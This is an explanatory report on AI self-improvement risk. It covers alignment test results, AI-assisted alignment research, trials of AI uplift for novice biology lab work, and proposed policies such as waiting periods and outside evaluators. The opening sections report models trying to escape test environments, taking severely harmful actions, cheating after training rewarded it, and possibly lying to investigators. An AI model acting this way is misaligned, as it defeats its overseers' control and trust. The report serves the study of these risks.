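Newer models do better on several tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

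Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that rewarding cheating in training is one cause of such behaviour. Developers can address this cause by removing faulty tasks and adding impossible ones that reward a model for stopping.

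Anthropic tried one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of such tasks and one without. It chose the one without, partly because staff found it much more usable, but now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It later retrained the model from a midpoint with more tasks of this kind. The retrained model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The methods seem to work, but a company may not use them if they make its product less convenient.

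OpenAI also reports progress on alignment. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI shelved the planned GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests.

It is hard to know how well these results predict behaviour in real situations. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the behaviour seen in the four incidents, and the company expects testing to become harder as models get better at recognising evaluations.

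A model can also become more dangerous while becoming better aligned. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but was also more capable of working around restrictions and more likely to work on its own. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks, it misbehaves five times as often overall. When a model does research on its own successor, a single serious case could be enough for people to lose control.

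### Whether AI can do the alignment research

If people cannot keep up with AI research on their own, AI might help them. Lehane wants OpenAI's supervised AI researchers to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. According to Kahn, some people hope self-improvement will lead to a breakthrough in alignment.

There is evidence that AI can help. Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers when working on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, although their result did not carry over cleanly to larger models. AI also made it possible to investigate the incidents of 2026. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol during their six days at OpenAI and said they could not have done a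 similar investigation in that time without AI.

The main objection is that people have to check this work, and checking it can be almost as hard as doing it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Wijk and colleagues well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often was hard to understand and failed to highlight the most important findings. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made those agents look better than they were. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

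They also had to consider whether the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was lying, because other copies of it had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack they were using it to investigate. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

Some alignment research is easier to check. The agents in Anthropic's supervision study had a score to improve, and people could see whether it went up. But developers do not yet have a score that measures whether a system much more intelligent than people will stay honest once it no longer depends on them. Unlike a mistake in ordinary software, which often causes a visible failure, a mistaken argument that a new system is safe may cause no trouble until the system is powerful enough to do serious harm. An AI could make such a mistake without malice, by producing the kind of argument that reviewers tend to approve.

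Conitzer objects that people would get no later chance to correct a fully automated alignment researcher. He considers one possible exception, an AI that simulates human beings faithfully enough to keep consulting them, but this is not feasible today. He also points out that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years that people do not seem to have clearly anticipated. This is a good reason to keep people involved, since an automated alignment researcher might be built to look only for failures its designers already knew about.

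Conitzer's impression is that even enthusiasts of automated alignment research do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today. The supervised version that Lehane describes avoids his objection as long as people can really check the work. Wijk and colleagues already had to take a substantial part of their analysis on trust when studying about a week of activity at one company.

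## Whether AI advice turns into laboratory ability

An AI's advice on laboratory work is easier to test than its advice on how to align a successor, because someone can follow it and see whether it works. Researchers have done this with harmless biology, comparing people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Two teams published the largest such studies in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict even though they tested models of about the same generation. Novices with AI answered far more biology questions correctly than those without it, but AI gave novices no significant advantage in a real laboratory.

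### Novices at a computer

In 2025 much of the concern about uplift came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems that virologists run into at work. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

A benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps a novice, because experts write the questions and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. It can also understate the help, because a person can ask several models follow-up questions and compare their answers, which most benchmarks do not allow for.

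Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore tested people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others could search the internet but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

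The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. This is a very large improvement, although people with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The questions were hard, and on several of the tests a person had to pick every correct statement in a list.

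Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts and 5.1 per cent for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the comparison does not show that novices with AI would match experts who also had it.

On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI. On one test of molecular biology, the model scored 49.2 per cent and the novices scored 25.3 per cent. The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of general knowledge, but a few of them had found questions from that test online.

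Ten people in the study answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between having AI and not having it, while most of the other 47 did a single coding task each. The results on the written tests therefore depend heavily on how those ten people worked. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because participants may have had difficulties they did not mention, and answering test questions differs from planning an attack.

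### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both AI and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

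From late June to late August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked separately on five laboratory tasks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the outcome. The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

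Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. They chose this demanding measure because anyone who fails one essential step of a real project fails the whole project. The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded. Most of the figures come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

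| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82 | 78 |
| Core task A | 69 | 55 |
| Core task B | 16 | 18 |
| Core task C | 18 | 12 |
| Additional task | 10 | 7 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2** | **6.6** |

### Reading a null result

Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79, so the AI group's success rate was about a fifth lower. But one more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead, with a ratio of 1.18.

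The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly, this means the data fit reasonably well with any true effect from AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would have been to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, the interval covers success rates with AI from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

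The trial found no significant difference, but AI may still have made one. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have been enough, but the tasks were much harder than they had expected.

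The trial can still rule out very large effects. If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks, about 17 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the core tasks, from a baseline of 6.6 per cent, but only four did. So in mid-2025 the benefit of AI at a computer did not fully carry over to the laboratory, though the trial cannot show whether a smaller benefit did.

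A smaller benefit could still matter. The interval for Hong and colleagues' main result easily includes the doubling of an attacker's chances that Amodei considered possible, and only just excludes a tripling.

### Signs of a smaller effect

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest on core task A, though it just missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner on average.

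This is some evidence that AI helped, but not strong evidence. Testing four tasks separately gives nearly a one in five chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if AI does nothing. Leaving out people who dropped out also weakens the comparison, because those who stayed in each group may differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A few people who start well can therefore raise their group's figures at every step. Still, AI may well have helped novices get started and get further before they failed.

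Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, under the model, the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent.

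The pooled estimate uses far more information than nine successes, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. It deserves less weight than the main result for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that success rates were low, and a team that can choose among several analyses is more likely to find an encouraging one. They also tried other models, and the broadly similar pooled estimates reduce this problem. Second, the model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so successes on easier tasks influence the estimate for harder ones.

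The model estimates that people with AI are 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate takes into account that a person who is good at one task is often good at the next, and that the benefit of AI probably varies from task to task. If a benefit of 1.4 times instead applied separately to each of three tasks in a row, people with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three.

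### Bad advice and inexperienced hands

One explanation for the weak result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

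Yet more than half of the group without AI completed core task A, which experts had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weak barrier.

Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the findings on core task B, the only core task on which the AI group did worse. Before starting the physical work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer, and AI should have been most useful there.

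Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 made the wrong choice in their last attempt and that four more chose the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, however skilled they were, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice, which made lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle, but many had requested several options at once and then used a wrong one.

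If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at the physical work. Better advice on this task would also not have been enough for people to complete the core tasks, since only 18 per cent of the AI group completed core task C.

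Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial. The improvement also makes the 2025 result less reassuring, because a company can correct a model's mistakes much faster than a novice can gain years of practice.

How people used the AI may have been part of the problem. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can be the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong. But people who uploaded more pictures or used AI more did no better on core task A, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check for such a link. More use may not help much if a novice cannot recognise a bad answer.

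### Other trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

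If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the study does not show what novices can do alone. The figures for a second attempt do not add up, because the paper describes one further success in the group without AI but gives its total as three. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory is more confident in its own summary, which says the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills.

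The team's observations of the volunteers may be the most useful part of the pilot. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

By mid-2026 researchers had published about a dozen trials comparing how people did on biology tasks with and without AI. Nearly all were done on paper or on a computer, and some included experts. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, people with doctorates in biology scored 0.88 points out of ten higher for accuracy with AI, and students scored 0.25 higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks with AI and 37 per cent without it, though even their best plans were not fully workable.

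These trials suggest that AI may help experts more than novices, at least with planning, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. No one seems to have published a controlled trial of how much AI helps experts with physical laboratory work.

### What forecasters expected

Before Hong and colleagues announced their results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

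| Median forecast for all three core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Virologists | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |
| All 77 forecasters | 27 per cent | 12 per cent |
| **Actual result** | **5.2 per cent** | **6.6 per cent** |

Most people overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance.

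The trial shows that the forecasters underestimated how hard the core tasks would be, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of completing them. If their forecast of 27 per cent for novices with AI had been right, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded. Only four did, and chance would almost never produce so low a result. But the forecast rise from 12 per cent without AI to 27 per cent with it is a 2.25-fold increase, which is within the trial's confidence interval.

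Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

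These figures include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, as well as attacks, so they are not estimates of AI-enabled bioterrorism. The forecasters' estimates also differed from one another by far more than the trial changed them. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

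Parry and colleagues then described a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 per cent of those without it. On that assumption, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who are already skilled, and if a novice who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

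The forecasters do not expect such a large effect soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI in a repeat of the trial was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves, and this group made its forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how much of the AI's bad advice had disappeared.

### What the laboratory trial leaves out

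Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests that readers of any AI safety test ask what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Hong and colleagues measured how much mid-2025 AI helped individual novices with harmless tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, so their result supports only limited claims about an attack in late 2026.

The trial's most serious limitation is probably that its models are old. GPT-5 came out near the end of the trial, and companies have released several generations since. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as future work, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

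Two other tests of newer models provide only indirect evidence, because neither shows what happens when a novice has to follow the AI's advice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, introduced 100 tasks in which an AI has to interpret raw laboratory results. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra does better at these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still have weaknesses. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work.

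The trial also leaves out experts, who could do more with the same advice. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5, working with biologists, had made one harmless laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. The result covers a single procedure and has no comparison group of experts working without AI, but it shows how much the benefit can differ when skilled people carry out the suggestions and report back. A test of novices may give a late warning, because AI could help trained people with dangerous work well before it could help beginners.

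The trial may underestimate what people could do, with or without AI. Each participant worked alone, whereas an attacker might belong to a group that could share the work. Participants could read online forums but could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home. They also had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

In other respects, the study made the work easier than a real project would be. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies. They divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even a participant who completed all three core tasks had not carried out a whole project. The tasks were also harmless stand-ins, and Active Site acknowledges that their products are generally simpler to make than some real viruses. A success rate of 5 or 6 per cent therefore does not mean that one novice in twenty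 could make a weapon.

The trial did not cover automated laboratories either. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses one in China where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of the equipment when it failed. The scientists did not test how much such a laboratory would help a novice.

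### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would test current models and have enough successes to detect a moderate effect. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, around four times as many as in the 2025 trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. Running a longer trial might cost less than recruiting more people. If 20 per cent of the group without AI succeeded in a longer trial, about 80 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling.

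The researchers should say in advance how large an effect would be worrying. A null result would then be reassuring if its confidence interval excluded an effect that large. In 2025 the confidence interval still included a doubling.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observation of how AI helps or misleads people. Rodriguez and colleagues show how valuable such observation is, but it cannot replace a comparison between large groups. A new trial could compare large groups while also recording every attempt and checking whether people failed because of the advice or the physical work.

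A study of whether AI advice improves laboratory ability would have to include people with different amounts of training, and some teams. Experts are harder to compare because one may have three years of experience and another twenty. Researchers could give each expert two equally difficult tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare each expert's two results. Measuring whether AI helps experts do something new would be harder, because nobody would know beforehand what success looks like.

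Luca Righetti, who co-authored the 2025 trial, argues in a post for METR that such trials should be run about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. He thinks the greater obstacle is finding people who can run the trials, since this one took four people more than a year of full-time work.

Even at that pace, the results would usually arrive after the models were in use. Four new leading models came out during the 2025 trial. Righetti thinks a delay of a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards, but a developer can't do that after releasing an open-weight model.

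## Measures proposed against runaway self-improvement

Proposed measures against runaway self-improvement range from making companies report how much of their research AI does to stopping the research altogether. The measures in between are outside inspection, tests a model must pass before it is used in the research, waiting periods, agreed slowdowns and international limits. Some of the lighter measures are already law in some states, but most of the others are still proposals.

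### Reports on automated research

Developers use a new model themselves before they sell it, so the first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear inside a company. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to give governments and auditors standard reports. These would include the share of research contributions that AI makes and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Both measures would help detect an explosion that had already begun. The reports would also cover how companies decide to give AI a larger role in research, how people oversee it, and any incidents involving models used internally.

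California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly addresses runaway self-improvement. It requires large developers of leading models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

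These laws leave companies a lot of freedom to choose what they measure. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research, while OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more.

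OpenAI supports both laws and a similar bill in Illinois. Lehane hopes that states will converge on common rules and that Congress will eventually adopt them, a process he calls "reverse federalism".

Reporting is cheap and restricts research very little, but the reports may come too late. If a company reached the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, about three new generations of models could appear between quarterly reports. Someone would also need the authority to act on the reports.

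### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside auditors could check whether the reports are true. Two of the California bills that Lehane endorsed in September 2026 would help create a profession of AI auditors. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, and the other would require auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that every leading developer let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors and has since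 begun working with such evaluators.

Amodei compares evaluators whom AI companies invite in to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The critic David Karpf objects to this comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. An invited evaluator can complain, but cannot impose a fine or stop a training run.

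Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report support Karpf's objection. A law could give evaluators a right of access and a protected right to publish, and let an agency punish companies that obstruct them. Chan and colleagues mention another possible model, the American nuclear regulator, which stations its own inspectors at power plants.

### Tests before internal use

Companies usually face the most scrutiny when they release a model to the public, but by then it may already have helped to build its successor. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies could be required to have independent evaluators test a model before it is used internally. They also suggest running some tests and research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that a model could not escape or send out its own files.

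Both kinds of measure can fail. Before Anthropic's four incidents, tests had missed the behaviour, and a configuration mistake defeated the isolation.

A company can hold back a model because of its own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

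OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product at a time of intense competition is encouraging. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. Cancelling a release also does not by itself prevent a company from using the model in research, and a rule against runaway self-improvement would have to cover that use too.

### Waiting periods

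Even a model that passes its tests could speed up research more than people can handle. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, measures to pace the most advanced AI, and a speed limit on self-improvement, which is the newest idea of the five.

Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years in minor ways, such as filtering data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any leading model that is significantly more capable. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the abilities of future leading models. A government agency could lengthen the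 wait substantially.

The wait sets a minimum generation time. The table shows how many generations could fit in a year if each model had to wait before starting work on its successor, and if none of that work could begin without that model.

| Waiting period | If each model takes 4 weeks to build | If each model takes 4 months to build |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 2.0 |
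| 90 days | 3.1 | 1.7 |

A wait between model generations would have the greatest effect when research is fastest, which is when people would most need it. A 90-day wait would cut the number of generations by about three quarters if each took four weeks, but by less than half if each took four months. The actual effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

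A waiting period also limits only how often new generations arrive, so each one could still be a very large improvement. In the earlier example with three-month generations, capability rose from 1 to 1,806 within a year.

Companies might also evade the speed limit by making many small improvements, none of which produces a "significantly" more capable model, or by presenting capabilities work as safety research. The limit therefore depends on the lighter measures, such as an evaluator inside the company, who could catch some of this.

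### Anthropic's 14 days

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a much shorter period than the proposed 60 to 90 days. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

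The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain only 84 days.

By the same calculation, Amodei's proposal for everyone else would gain much more time, between 12 and 18 months from six waits of 60 to 90 days. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. The proposed law might therefore provide roughly that much time, while Anthropic's own version would provide far less. Both calculations probably overstate the gain, because they leave out any progress toward the next model during the wait.

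Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that developers can use a delay productively, though fixing ordinary security problems is easier than learning to align a superintelligence.

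### Limits on capability

Chan and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider directly limiting how much AI may improve within a given period. This would address the main weakness of a waiting period, because a company could not make up for having fewer generations of AI by improving each one more.

A limit on the pace of improvement is hard to enforce because the pace is hard to measure. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, but different analyses of its data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the law had allowed no more than a doubling, the company and the regulator could each have found an analysis to support their side. A company might also choose tests on which its models improve slowly. A waiting period is easier to enforce because it starts on a particular day and forbids particular uses.

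OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. One reason, Altman and Brockman argue in their memo, is that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". OpenAI has not yet specified the limits, so it is hard to judge whether they would slow anyone down.

### An agreed slowdown

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government to prepare for a slowdown. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and called for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask them to do so immediately.

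After Amodei's September essay, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He also wants the government's support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and would make some forms of coordination legally difficult.

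David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He said they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. But he rejected any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks also opposed a government approval system, and argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

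Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and the European Union is about to strengthen it. From 9 December 2026, its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. But compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Product liability is also poorly suited to a model that a company never sells and uses only to build other models.

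### Where federal policy stands

The American government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future laws only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

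The accord makes outside evaluation a shared expectation, but it is a moral promise, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. In September, Lehane wrote that several serious safety proposals were taking shape in Congress and asked lawmakers to act before adjourning. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that month that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry.

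VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on 30 November, within hours of one another. Amodei's plan would let the government block the training or release of a model. Michael Parekh points out in his newsletter that Congress may be more receptive to the companies in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. But Trump will still be president, and a change of majority does not guarantee agreement on what a law should require.

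### Limits that cross borders

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory, so Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls on advanced chips. China may not be eager to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Such a channel for reporting incidents could help prevent an accident from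 turning into a conflict, but neither country has agreed to limit its research.

A serious limit on self-improvement would need verification, since each side would fear the other was cheating. Inspectors can look for very large data centres, which are hard to hide. But AI software can improve itself on computers that a country already has, so inspectors would need to know what those computers were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that carry out automated AI research, and ways to pause particular tasks there. They also call for more work on how to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to distinguish this research from ordinary programming without exposing military or commercial secrets.

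A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume it has recently, the same computers could do about six times as much work after a year. The two countries would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated AI research. Deterrence could discourage cheating, but it could also be dangerous, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten to attack first, or do so. Chan and colleagues recommend war games to explore these situations before leaders face them.

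### A halt

Some people want to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. Häggström compares the AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough when the driver doesn't know where the edge is. On this view, which MIRI broadly shares, a waiting period only postpones the disaster.

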